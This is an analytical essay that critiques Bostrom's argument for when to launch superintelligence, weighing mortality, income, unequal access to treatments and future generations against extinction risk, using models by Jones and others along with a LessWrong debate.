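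That result depends on the progress he assumes. At 2024 death rates, the figures from Arias and colleagues imply that the son will live to about 80 on average, his mother to 82 and his grandfather to 89. The grandfather's total is highest because he has already survived to 80. For the son to live as long, medicine must add almost ten years to his life. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026) summarises the evidence on whether it will. The record for national life expectancy has risen by about 2.5 years per decade since 1840, and forty years of that trend would be enough. But a 2024 study of the ten longest-lived populations found that gains had slowed sharply between 1990 and 2019. If they stay slow, counting total years gives priority to the young and so favours delay over speed.

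Bostrom calls the fourth measure the "full cup". On this view it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. It favours a much later launch, because the grandfather is already past 70 and the son still has most of those years ahead of him. In a strict version, only the years before 70 count. At current death rates, the son can already expect to live 47 of the 50 years between 20 and 70, so if life after a launch is no better than now, a success would add about two years. The highest risk at which he should prefer launching now to never launching then falls from 96 percent to about 4 percent.

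Few people would hold a view that strict, and Bostrom rejects the milder form too. He suspects that people who find 70 years long enough are thinking of old age as it is now, with its pain, loneliness and failing health. He sees no reason why a year should be worth less to someone born more than 70 years earlier if they had their youth back, their friends were still alive and the world was richer. He adds that many very old people, even in hospital, want to go on living. His argument is convincing about the value of the years, since the grandfather would have as much to look forward to as anyone if a launch did make people young again.

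It is less convincing against the related "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which Bostrom discusses only in a footnote. On that view, someone who dies before reaching a normal lifespan misses out on a fair share of life, so people who haven't yet reached it should have priority for treatment. The grandfather may well enjoy another thousand years, but his grandson can still object to risking his own first 70 for a man who has already had his. Bostrom points out that if living to 500 became normal, a fair innings would presumably grow as well. But until a launch succeeds, 500 isn't normal for anyone, so the grandson's objection still holds.

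If the planner counts the son's survival double on these grounds, the best launch date moves from about 8 years away to about 10. But the fair innings view can also favor an earlier launch, because the woman of 30 who expects to die at 35 has the strongest claim of all, and she wants the launch today. Applying the view to the whole world means weighing healthy young people against young people who are dying, which requires data on illness as well as age.

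### Children and parents

So far each member of the family has considered only their own interests. Old people may want more caution for their grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom notes that young people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He thinks these two effects might roughly cancel out. He finds the effect of friendship unclear, since the very old have lost many friends and the very young have not made many yet.

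If the grandfather and grandson each care as much about the other's survival as about their own, their concerns for each other don't cancel out. They agree on a date about 6 years from now, which is three years later than the grandfather would choose for himself and 21 years earlier than the grandson would. The date moves closer to the grandfather's choice because a delay of a few years does moderate harm to a man of 80, while a delay of 27 years is certain to kill him. Love for an old relative therefore gives a young person a strong reason to accept more risk, at least if they love the relative nearly as much as themselves.

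If the planner gives the grandfather's wishes extra weight because he is worse off, that also gives extra weight to his concern for his grandson, who benefits from delay. Bostrom expects this to push the best date slightly later, but calls the effect subtle and second-order.

Bostrom leaves another asymmetry out of this comparison. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of how the risks of one's own death and of human extinction affect people's impatience, finds that having children can partly make up for the first risk but not the second. The grandfather's daughter and grandson would outlive him if he died of a stroke, but not if a launch killed everyone. The timing formula treats both deaths as the same loss to him. A parent who takes comfort in leaving children behind should accept less risk from a launch than the formula allows, whatever his age.

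### Decision-makers who can always wait

The people who decide on a launch may not resemble the people it affects. In another footnote, Bostrom imagines that the decision-makers always come from a group that is neither very old nor very sick. They might sensibly prefer to wait for decades, and by then a new group would have replaced them, with its own reasons to wait. The launch could be postponed again and again without anybody being inconsistent. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

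The calculations support part of this worry. Suppose a council's members are always 50, because younger people replace them every year. At a 50 percent risk, the original members would want to launch in 15 years. But each new council has a 50-year-old's low risk of dying, so it keeps waiting until the AI risk has fallen to about 3 percent, which takes about 25 years. By then more than a quarter of the original members have died, along with nearly everyone who was 80 at the start.

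The delay does end, though. As long as safety work makes steady progress, the risk eventually drops below any council's threshold, and once progress stops there is little reason to keep waiting. Bostrom suggests a different cause for a delay that never ends, which is that people might keep putting off an immediate danger, like a swimmer hesitating at the edge of cold water.

The bias can also go the other way. An 80-year-old head of state or company founder who considered only his own survival would launch after three years, at a risk of 36 percent, even though most of the people he exposed to that risk would benefit from waiting longer. A decision-maker can be unrepresentative by being too young or too old, and Bostrom's footnote covers only one of these cases.

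### Living longer without superintelligence

All these estimates of what people lose by waiting assume that people will keep aging and dying as they do now. A commenter who writes as DaystarEld complained that Bostrom never estimates the odds of developing an anti-aging treatment without superintelligence, and argued that the paper therefore represents a "60+ year old with cancer and no family" rather than living people in general.

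The family example largely supports this. If a treatment developed without superintelligence arrived in 20 years and kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a 20-year-old's, the son would have a 97 percent chance of living to receive it and his mother 83 percent. Both chances are better than any launch date for superintelligence can give them if the AI risk today is 50 percent. They would not need superintelligence to live longer, so they could wait until it was extremely safe. The treatment would be nearly worthless to the grandfather, who has a 4 percent chance of reaching 100. Progress in ordinary medicine would widen the disagreement between young and old unless it came very soon.

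Bostrom makes a similar point about expected treatments. If everyone became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to postpone the launch by 50 years. About as many people would die during that delay as would die during a ten-year delay now. The longer delay could make sense as soon as people have good reason to expect the treatment, even before anyone has received it.

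Both sides are weakest on how likely such a treatment is. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* reports broad agreement that further large gains depend on slowing aging, since curing one disease at a time achieves less and less. Recent gains have mostly had other causes. American life expectancy rose by 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024, and Arias and colleagues attribute the largest part of that to fewer deaths from unintentional injuries, a category that includes accidents and overdoses. That gives the son little reason to count on a cure for aging by 2046. But he doesn't have to bet on one now. He loses almost nothing by waiting ten years to see how the research goes, while his grandfather can't wait that long.

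In his replies to readers, Bostrom hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity medicine, and saw this as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. He wrote that if people could somehow become safe, both individually and collectively, the interests of existing people would favour a much slower and more cautious pace. He also warned that nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could strike during a delay. Such dangers matter most to the young, who face few other risks of death. If they added half a percentage point to everyone's yearly risk of death, the son's best delay would shrink from 27 years to about 20, while his grandfather's would hardly change.

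Other readers asked why the paper ignores cryonics, which stores a body or brain at very low temperature after death in the hope that later technology can revive the person. If it worked, death during the wait would not be final. Suppose preservation has an even chance of working, and revival requires a successful launch. The grandfather's best delay then roughly doubles, to a little over six years. For the woman with five years to live, the launch-now threshold drops from 65 to 49 percent, so she no longer has a clear reason to hurry at a 50 percent risk.

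Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that existing cryonics methods preserve people well enough for later revival, and have done so for decades. Hardly anyone uses them, however, and he sees formidable social obstacles, including the prospect of waking up cut off from the life one knew. These are good reasons to leave cryonics out of an average for all of humanity, but someone who has already signed up need not accept the same risk as a neighbour who has not.

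## Wealth and the value of growth: limits from 2 to 33 percent

The family's limits depended almost entirely on each member's life expectancy. But superintelligence might also make people much richer, which could matter as much as extra years to someone who is poor now. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. His main answers for growth alone range from about 2 to about 33 percent, and nearly all of that variation comes from one assumption about how much people value extra money.

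Jones imagines a planner who can run an advanced AI for as many years as she likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption, or what they spend on living, by 10 percent, compared with average American growth of about 2 percent a year since the 1870s. Each year of use also carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, a figure Jones says he made up to illustrate the tradeoff.

To compare the two, the planner needs a price for life. American policymakers commonly value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, which is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. For each future year of life at stake, running the AI a little longer brings growth worth 10 percent of a year's consumption. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing that year of life, which is an expected loss of 6 percent of a year's consumption. The gain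 is larger, so she goes ahead. She stops once people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

### How fast extra money loses its value

When she reaches that point depends on utility curvature, which is how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. Suppose a year of life at the average American's present consumption has a value of 6. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, about 0.7. A year at twice the consumption is then worth 6.7, at four times 7.4, and at 55 times 10. Economists give this case a curvature of 1. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. A year is worth 6.5 at twice the consumption and 6.75 at four times, and no amount of money ever takes it past 7. (Economists also write this curvature as γ, but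 Bostrom's γ of 0.26 measured how fast additional years lose value, not additional money.)

With logarithmic utility, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. If the curvature of utility is 2, she stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk is 4 percent. If it is 3, she stops after less than two and a half years, with a total risk of 2 percent. In all three cases, people have more to lose and less use for further money as they get richer, but this happens much sooner when the curvature is stronger.

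The planner stops at 33 percent, the total extinction risk built up over four decades, because one more year is no longer worth the danger. She would accept up to 40 percent if she had to take or refuse the 55-fold increase as a package. The result also depends heavily on the annual risk. If that risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss is 12 against a gain of 10, and she won't switch the AI on for even one year, even with logarithmic utility.

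### Longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, which is closer to a launch, the extinction risk comes once, at the start. If people survive, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 or becomes unlimited immediately. The table shows the highest risk at which his planner prefers using the AI to never using it.

| What a success brings | Curvature about 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
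|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With a curvature of 2, unlimited wealth is worth only a 7 percent risk. It raises the value of a year from 6 to 7 at most, which would justify a 14 percent risk if people would otherwise get no richer. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would deliver much of the improvement anyway, and this halves the limit. Houlden (2024), who summarized and extended the model for non-economists, also found that allowing for growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks.

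With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses utility functions with stronger curvature.

The jump in the third row comes from medicine. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1 percent to half a percent, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. Extra years don't lose value the way extra money does, since each one is still worth 6 or more. For a cautious planner with a curvature of 2, his formula gives a limit of about 26 percent for the longer lives alone and 5 percent for the faster growth alone.

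These limits all come from comparing using the AI with never using it. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better while safety work is lowering the risk, and that calculations like his apply once the risk can fall no further.

### Paying to make the risk smaller

A person can accept a risk and still want to spend a lot on reducing it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly output per person.

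In Jones's main case, the danger comes once, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones concludes that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year until then. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent, though in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

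Jones's figure of 15.8 percent of GDP seems to contain an accounting mistake, because his formula appears to count ten years of safety gains but only one year of costs. Ten years of such spending would cost about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000 per person at the $56,000 a year he uses. By his own figures, it would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. With all ten years of costs counted, a 1 percent risk would justify no spending in the main case, a 5 percent risk about 8 percent of GDP, and a 10 percent risk the original 15.8 percent. His general argument still works if the risk is that large or if safety work is much cheaper than he assumes, but for a 1 percent risk it is weaker than he presents it.

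### The average American and everybody else

All these figures assume a person who consumes as much as the average American. Jones points out that poorer people would be more willing to risk their lives for a higher standard of living, and rich people less willing. The size of the difference again depends on the curvature. The next table uses his utility formulas to show the highest risk each person would accept if a successful launch would permanently double their consumption without changing how long they live.

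| Consumption now | Logarithmic | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 a year | 12% | 17% | 25% |
| $40,000 a year | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| $80,000 a year | 9% | 4% | 1.4% |

With logarithmic utility, rich and poor nearly agree on how much risk to accept. The stronger curvatures make the average person more cautious, but they also widen the disagreement between rich and poor, because extra money helps the poor much more than the rich. In the first model, with a curvature of 2 and a danger of 1 percent a year, someone who lives on $20,000 would want to run the AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11 percent. Anyone who consumes more than about $63,000 would not want to run it at all. The planner accepts a 4 percent risk, which is too low for the poorer person and too high for the richer one.

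The formulas stop making sense for people who are poorer still. With a curvature of 2, a life on less than about $5,700 a year counts as worse than death, and with a curvature of 3 the cutoff is about $11,000. Taken literally, the formulas imply that people below those cutoffs should accept any risk. This result comes from fitting the formulas to the average American and isn't evidence of how the world's poor value their lives. Because of it, putting the poorest countries' incomes into this model can't give a global limit.

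### What people pay to stay alive

Economists estimate how people weigh money against the risk of death from what they would pay for a little more safety, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It is lower in poor countries because people there have less money to give up, so it does not measure whose life matters more.

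*Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people in low-income countries would pay about 36 international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices, for that one-in-10,000 reduction, and people in high-income countries about 1,029. But these figures are mostly extrapolated from the United States, and they assume that the value rises in proportion to income. Under another assumption that Pega and colleagues consider reasonable, the low-income figure falls to about 6. The evidence from poorer countries is limited. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) found only 26 studies for 172 low- and middle-income countries.

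Whether rich and poor people should accept different risks depends heavily on whether the value of a year of life rises faster than income. If it rises in proportion to income, a year of life is worth the same number of years' consumption to a farmer in Malawi as to a dentist in Munich, and both should accept about the same risk for the same percentage gain. If it rises faster, the farmer should accept more risk than the dentist. According to Jones's formulas, each additional 1 percent of income should raise the value by about 1.2 percent with logarithmic utility, 2.2 percent with a curvature of 2 and 3.2 percent with a curvature of 3.

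The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, pooled 276 studies from 49 countries in *Potential VSL adjustment factors* (2025). Its main estimates were that the value of a statistical life rises by about 1.0 to 1.1 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. For low- and middle-income countries alone, the estimates ranged from 1.16 to 2.14 percent. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* puts the figure within the United States at 0.5 to 0.7 percent, which would mean that rich Americans accept more risk than poor ones for the same percentage raise.

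This evidence fits logarithmic utility better than the stronger curvatures, so it offers little support for the lowest of Jones's limits. It also offers little support for the idea that poverty by itself makes people far more willing to gamble. But it can't settle either question, because hardly any of the studies come from the poorest countries, and they measure tiny changes in risk, whereas a launch might kill everyone at once.

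### When death is near

The amount people would pay for safety might also depend on their age. *Pandemic risk*, a paper on the expected costs of pandemics, states that younger people generally place a higher value on reducing their risk of death than older people do. But in *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, the OECD advises governments against adjusting the value of a statistical life (VSL) for age, because the evidence isn't robust enough.

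But old people are often closer to death, which can make them pay more for safety. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the "dead-anyway effect". Money is usually worth less to people after they die, so someone who will probably die soon gives up little by spending it. A patient with a fatal disease may rationally spend nearly everything on a small chance of a cure. In the simplest case, with no heirs and no insurance, a person with an even chance of dying would pay twice as much for each percentage point of survival as an otherwise identical person who is almost sure to live.

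Two things can weaken or reverse the effect. Paying for a large reduction in risk makes a person poorer, so giving up each further dollar hurts more. People may also care about their heirs. Breyer and Felder (2002), in *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, show that a parent whose wealth is mostly future earnings may pay less for safety as the danger grows, because the family will need the savings if those earnings disappear. They call the evidence inconclusive and cite a questionnaire study in which people mostly offered more when their initial risk was smaller.

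If the effect is real, willingness to pay is a bad measure of who most needs an early launch. A dying millionaire might offer his whole fortune for an early launch mainly because he has no other use for the money, while a dying labourer who may want it just as much can offer almost nothing. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore propose that governments correct for the effect by asking what people would choose if they did not yet know their own wealth and risks.

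### Less to lose and more to gain

Bostrom's claim that the worse off have "less to lose and more to gain" does not depend on what anyone would pay. For the poor, he bases it partly on quality of life and partly on life expectancy, arguing that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average even though they are younger. He expects these countries to catch up somewhat in the coming decades, but not enough to change his conclusion.

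Even if Bostrom is right, the difference in remaining years adds little support to his case. Suppose people in a poor country have 35 years left on average and people in a rich one have 42. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, his formula gives launch-now thresholds of 21 and 18 percent. The difference may also go the other way. As the family of three showed, the best launch date depends mostly on people's risk of dying in the next few years, and a young population can have a lower death rate this year than an old one even if its members will die at an earlier age. On that measure, people in many poor countries may have more reason to wait than Bostrom supposes. The case for launching sooner on their behalf therefore depends mainly on how much better their lives would become.

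### If the treatments reach only the rich

Both models assume that success benefits everyone. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, and that participants in the launch might get a disproportionate share of the profits, but he leaves such questions outside the scope of his paper. If the poor are one of his reasons for speed, he needs to address these questions, because that reason depends on the poor having more to gain.

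With a curvature of 2, the person who lives on $20,000 a year would accept a 17 percent risk to double her consumption. If most of the growth goes to people who own shares in AI companies and she gets a 10 percent raise, her limit is 3.5 percent, slightly below that of the person on $80,000 whose consumption doubles.

Unequal access to medicine has the same effect. Jones's planner, with a curvature of 2, accepts a 29 percent risk when everyone's death rate halves. If everyone shares the growth but only the richest tenth live longer, the planner's limit drops to about 8 percent. The limit for the other nine tenths is 4.9 percent, so even this more careful planner would expose most people to more danger than the benefits are worth to them. Someone who gets neither the growth nor the treatments should accept no risk, because a launch could kill them and would bring them no benefit.

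Supporters of an early launch can answer that new treatments start out expensive and then spread, as HIV drugs did. Effective combinations came into use in rich countries in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year, and tens of millions of people now take such drugs, most of them in Africa. A superintelligence might also make treatments far cheaper to produce than drug companies can today. But millions of Africans died of AIDS before the drugs reached them, and the spread took foreign aid and years of campaigning as well as falling prices. Bostrom himself expects that medical advances from AI just short of AGI would need long trials and then more time to reach people worldwide.

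Slow spread of the treatments weakens the argument less than permanent exclusion does. If they reach poor countries 20 years after the launch, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching drops only from 97 to about 95 percent in Bostrom's simplest calculation, because most people would still be alive to benefit.

If the treatments take 20 years to reach poor countries, an 80-year-old man there gains almost nothing from a launch that a man his age in a rich country urgently wants, because few people of 80 live to 100. The delay gives a 50-year-old woman there more reason to hurry. The treatments would reach her at 70, when her chance of dying each year would be about 2 percent (at American death rates), up from 0.4 percent now. Each year the launch is postponed would therefore add more to her risk of dying before they arrive, and her launch-now threshold rises from 3 to about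 15 percent.

The poor also cannot count on ordinary growth to pay for expensive treatments soon. The projections that Pega and colleagues use imply that incomes in today's low-income countries will grow almost eightfold by 2100, but will still be about a quarter below the present level of upper-middle-income countries. A share in faster growth is therefore more valuable to people there, but they also depend more on someone else deciding to give them one.

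People's limits also depend on whether they know in advance who will get the treatments. In the earlier example, a success that gave long lives to a tenth of the population produced a limit of 77 percent for the average person. A poor woman with a one in ten chance of being in that tenth would have the same limit if she cared only about her expected years, but her limit is zero if she knows she won't be in it. A credible guarantee of access, made before the launch, would therefore give her more reason to favor speed than another thousand years of life for those who get the treatments.

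## Counting people who are not yet born

All the limits so far are for people alive today. Counting people who may be born later changes the answer far more than anyone's age, health or income does. Bostrom has made arguments that count only living people and arguments that count future people too. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he asked how fast humanity should develop technology if every possible future life matters. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so every year before people settle other solar systems wastes fuel that could have supported an enormous number of lives. He still concluded that safety matters much more than speed.

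The future he had in mind could last for billions of years. If it lasts one billion, starting ten million years late removes 1 percent of it, while extinction removes all of it. He therefore estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

The 2003 paper also considered a utilitarian who counts only existing people. She can't be as patient, because a future that begins after her contemporaries have died is worth nothing to them. She must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age first, which gives her a reason to want faster technology. In the 2026 paper, if the risk today is 20 percent, lowering it by one percentage point gives the average living person 14 more expected years of life, while a year's delay takes away about 27. A one-point reduction in risk then justifies a delay of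 at most about six months.

Häggström calls the 2026 paper's focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. The emphasis is new, but Bostrom had reached much the same conclusion about living people 23 years earlier, so the paper doesn't prove that he changed his mind. He originally planned to work out the best launch date from the impersonal view as well, but he explains in his introduction to the online version that he set this aside to keep the text from getting too long, and that the work "might never get done". Someone who reads only the 2026 paper therefore sees only the side of the comparison that favors launching sooner.

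### How long a longtermist would wait

A longtermist who thinks a point of safety is worth ten million years would not wait that long. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a rule for choosing the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of realising its potential. The rule resembles the one for the family of three, but uses the yearly chance of humanity perishing from some other cause instead of a person's yearly chance of dying.

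Suppose again that the AI risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, the best launch date is 29 years away, when the AI risk is a little under 1 percent. If that chance is only 0.01 percent, the best date is 51 years away, when the AI risk is below 0.1 percent. Both rates are illustrations, since nobody knows the true ones. The woman in the first example, who would wait a century for a risk close to zero, must think that other dangers are very small or that safety work will be slow.

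This year, she and a healthy 20-year-old want nearly the same thing. His chance of dying within the year is 0.07 percent. If she puts humanity's chance of perishing from other causes this year at 0.07 percent too, neither of them wants a launch until the AI risk is below 1 percent. Their preferences diverge later because his yearly chance of dying rises as he ages, while humanity's, in this model, does not.

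She also has a reason to fear a pause, because it might never end. A ten-year pause would cut the risk from 20 to 7 percent. If she placed no value on a world that never builds superintelligence, she should support the pause only if its chance of becoming permanent is below 14 percent. Most people who care about the future would place some value on such a world, and the more they value it, the less a permanent pause should worry them.

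An impersonal view doesn't automatically favour caution either. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares an AI catastrophe with an asteroid strike. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build a later civilisation, whereas AI systems that killed humanity would still exist afterwards. If a utilitarian who counts every mind equally thinks those systems could have lives worth counting, she will consider extinction by AI a smaller loss than extinction by asteroid, and her acceptable risk will go up. Most people will see that conclusion as a reason to doubt her theory. But it means that counting future people doesn't produce a limit on risk until somebody decides whether the future has to be human.

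### Giving up a tenth

Few people hold either view in its pure form. One of Bostrom's readers programmed the timing model to see what happens if living people care a little about later generations. He assumed they would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for those generations and left everything else unchanged.

If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the self-interested delay is 8 months, and the average person can then expect to live 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years, lengthens the delay to 11 years, and lowers the risk at launch from about 19 percent to 6 percent. The same sacrifice moved every launch date in Bostrom's main table back by at least four years, and many by 10 to 20. The reader also tried a sacrifice of half, which postponed every launch by at least 28 years. In the 20 percent case, the delay becomes about 38 years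 and the risk falls to 0.4 percent, so most of the reduction in risk comes from giving up the first tenth.

Bostrom's basic result is less robust than he claims. A modest change in whom people care about moved the delays by a decade, compared with a few years for the changes he tried.

The reader's average hides who makes the sacrifice. In the formula, an 11-year wait reduces an 80-year-old's expected years from 1,120 to 393, a loss of 65 percent. A 20-year-old loses about 3 percent compared with launching in four years, the best date for him. The 80-year-old, who would launch today, makes nearly the whole sacrifice, and the average is the same whether or not he agreed to it.

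The contrast is greater with actual death rates. The table shows the chance of being alive at the launch and surviving it, based on American rates for 2024.

| | Son, 20 | Mother, 50 | Grandfather, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch today, at 20% risk | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Launch in 11 years, at 6% risk | 93% | 87% | 36% |
| Best date for that person alone | in more than 20 years | in about 9 years | today |

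The son gives up nothing compared with a launch today and would wait another decade if he could. His mother does about as well as she can. Only the grandfather loses, giving up more than half of his chance. For the world as a whole, with the real global death rate of 0.8 percent a year instead of the model's 2.5 percent, a planner who cares only about living people would already choose a delay of about 11 years, or slightly less once she accounts for their aging. The delay that the reader presented as a gift to future generations is roughly what the average living person should want anyway, though it is still a large sacrifice for the old and the dying.

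A planner could spread the burden more fairly by requiring that nobody lose more than a tenth of what a launch today would give them. For the grandfather, that allows a delay of a little over three years, which would lower the risk to about 14 percent. For the woman of 30 with five years to live, it allows only seven months. Protecting the worst-placed person from heavy sacrifice therefore does very little for future generations, because most of the sacrifice needed to do much for them would come from people who are close to death.

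### Whether living people care if humanity survives

Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison ignores what the patient wants, and he thinks one thing people want is for the world not to end. If so, extinction harms living people beyond the years of life they lose, and even someone who counts only living people has to include that harm. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences but answered that they belong in the analysis of extinction risk that he had set aside. This isn't a good answer, because Kulveit's point was about the wishes of existing people, whom the paper sets out to represent.

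Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the discussion took place, was much harsher. He compared the paper's standpoint to that of someone who doesn't mind killing others to stay alive. He also applied the same reasoning to earlier generations. In his example, an alchemist in the year 1300 offers a 5 percent chance that everyone will live for 1,400 years and a 95 percent chance that everyone will die. The offer would raise the average remaining lifespan of people with 30 years left to 70 years. If they had accepted, humanity would probably have ended then. Someone with a person-affecting view can reply that the billions of people who would never have lived are not victims. Habryka presumably meant his example for people who find that reply unbelievable.

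The comparison with a killer is unfair, though, because someone who wants an early launch to save eight billion strangers isn't selfish, even if she is badly wrong. Another commenter pointed out that some people hold person-affecting views because they want to be as altruistic as possible, and that altruism doesn't obviously require creating happy people while existing ones suffer.

Habryka and Bostrom then argued about what governments value. Habryka cited climate rules that look decades ahead and plans to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. He was confident that almost any politician would call it catastrophic if everyone became infertile, even if all living people lived happily. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on such things than on amenities for the current population, and that they leave later generations with debt. In his view, "benefit existing citizens" describes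 their conduct better than "treat all possible future people equally". Habryka accepted this, but said that caring less about future people is drastically different from being indifferent to extinction. Habryka's argument is stronger, because a government can neglect the year 2300 in its budget and still regard the end of its country as a disaster.

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, challenged the claim that people care strongly about humanity's distant future and asked how anyone would test it. Every test he could think of seemed to count against it. People across the world are having fewer children, they save little for the distant future, and their political debates are almost entirely about the living. Even with climate change, which looks like an exception, emissions have kept rising through decades of concern. He granted that most people have some concern for humanity's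 future, but argued that it would have to be very strong to outweigh their interest in whether they get Alzheimer's disease or whether their parents die.

The birth rate is weak evidence that people are indifferent to future generations. A couple who stop at one child may lack money or energy, and a second child would do almost nothing to prevent extinction anyway. Saving rates are not much better evidence, since money in a pension fund doesn't prevent extinction either. Opposition to policies that would benefit future people is more relevant, but it has another explanation. In *How Much Do We Value Future Generations*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020) found that people were willing to lower their standard of living so that future people could have better lives. Many of the same people opposed policies to reduce global warming or the national debt. A significant part of their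 apparent indifference came from doubt that government action would bring the promised benefits. This doesn't refute Barnett, because telling an interviewer that you would accept a lower standard of living requires no sacrifice, but it does make a vote against a carbon tax poor evidence that the voter doesn't care about future generations.

Barnett also cited *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber. They asked people in Britain and the United States to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most thought extinction was the worst. The researchers then asked which step was worse, from no deaths to 80 percent or from 80 percent to everyone. Just under a quarter chose the second step, although only that step ends all future generations. Barnett accurately quoted their conclusion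 that, when asked in the most straightforward way, people don't find extinction uniquely bad.

But more people chose the second step when the researchers changed the question. A little under half chose it when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and a similar share did when the species was zebras. The share also rose after a prompt to think about long-term consequences, and a clear majority chose the second step when survival would lead to a very good future. Schubert and his colleagues concluded that the immediate deaths had dominated people's attention. The participants also said that humanity should prevent its own extinction. The study therefore supports Barnett's view that people think first of the living, but not the idea that they don't mind what happens afterwards.

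In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues cite the same 2019 study as showing that most people do not want humanity to go extinct relatively soon. In their own first experiment, people preferred a small humanity that lasts (for example, a million people at a time for 300,000 years) to one that ends sooner. The researchers take this as evidence that people value humanity's continued existence for its own sake, not only for the well-being of the people who would be alive.

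The timing formula can include such a wish. Suppose the average living person regards the end of humanity as a loss beyond her own death, and would mind it even if she died before the launch. Suppose also that the risk is 20 percent and progress is 10 percent a year. If this loss is as bad to her as losing 140 years of her own life, her best delay rises from 8 months to about a year and a half. If it is as bad as losing 1,400 years, her best delay is about seven years, and if it is ten times as bad as that, almost 28 years. Bostrom's model sets this loss at zero. Habryka is right that zero is wrong for most people, but Barnett may still be right that the true figure is modest.

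Barnett's main moral objection to longtermism, which does not depend on surveys, is that if each of an astronomical number of possible people has significant weight, the eight billion alive today become a rounding error. He calls this a ghastly moral stance. It is a serious problem for anyone who simply adds up lives. Bostrom suggests a way around it when he describes the person-affecting view as one caucus in a "moral parliament", where different moral views bargain with each other. Future generations would then have a limited number of seats, however many people they might include. The reader's tenth of life expectancy looks like the sort of deal such a parliament might reach, but the idea does not specify how many seats each view should get.

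### Killing 97 percent of people, or risking everyone at 97 percent

The second objection from the reader who re-ran the model builds on Bostrom's footnote about P(doom) as the expected share of humanity that dies. He imagined two deals. In the first, there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97 percent of people certainly die and the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Both deals give people an average of 42 years, so the simplest version of the model prefers either one to never launching.

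Most people would find the second deal monstrous. Yet it leaves about 240 million survivors, roughly as many people as lived in Roman times, who could have children and rebuild. The first deal most likely leaves nobody. The reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about the future should therefore think the first deal is worse than the second, and so must be horrible too.

The reader added that the argument also works against the more elaborate models, though with a smaller number. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch in the timing model is when the risk is still 32 percent. By the same argument, killing 32 percent of humanity to give the rest long lives would also be an atrocity.

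Bostrom gave two reasons for treating the deals differently. First, killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress to continue is not, even if the consequences are the same. Second, a lottery leaves people extremely unequal, with most dead and a few living for centuries, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

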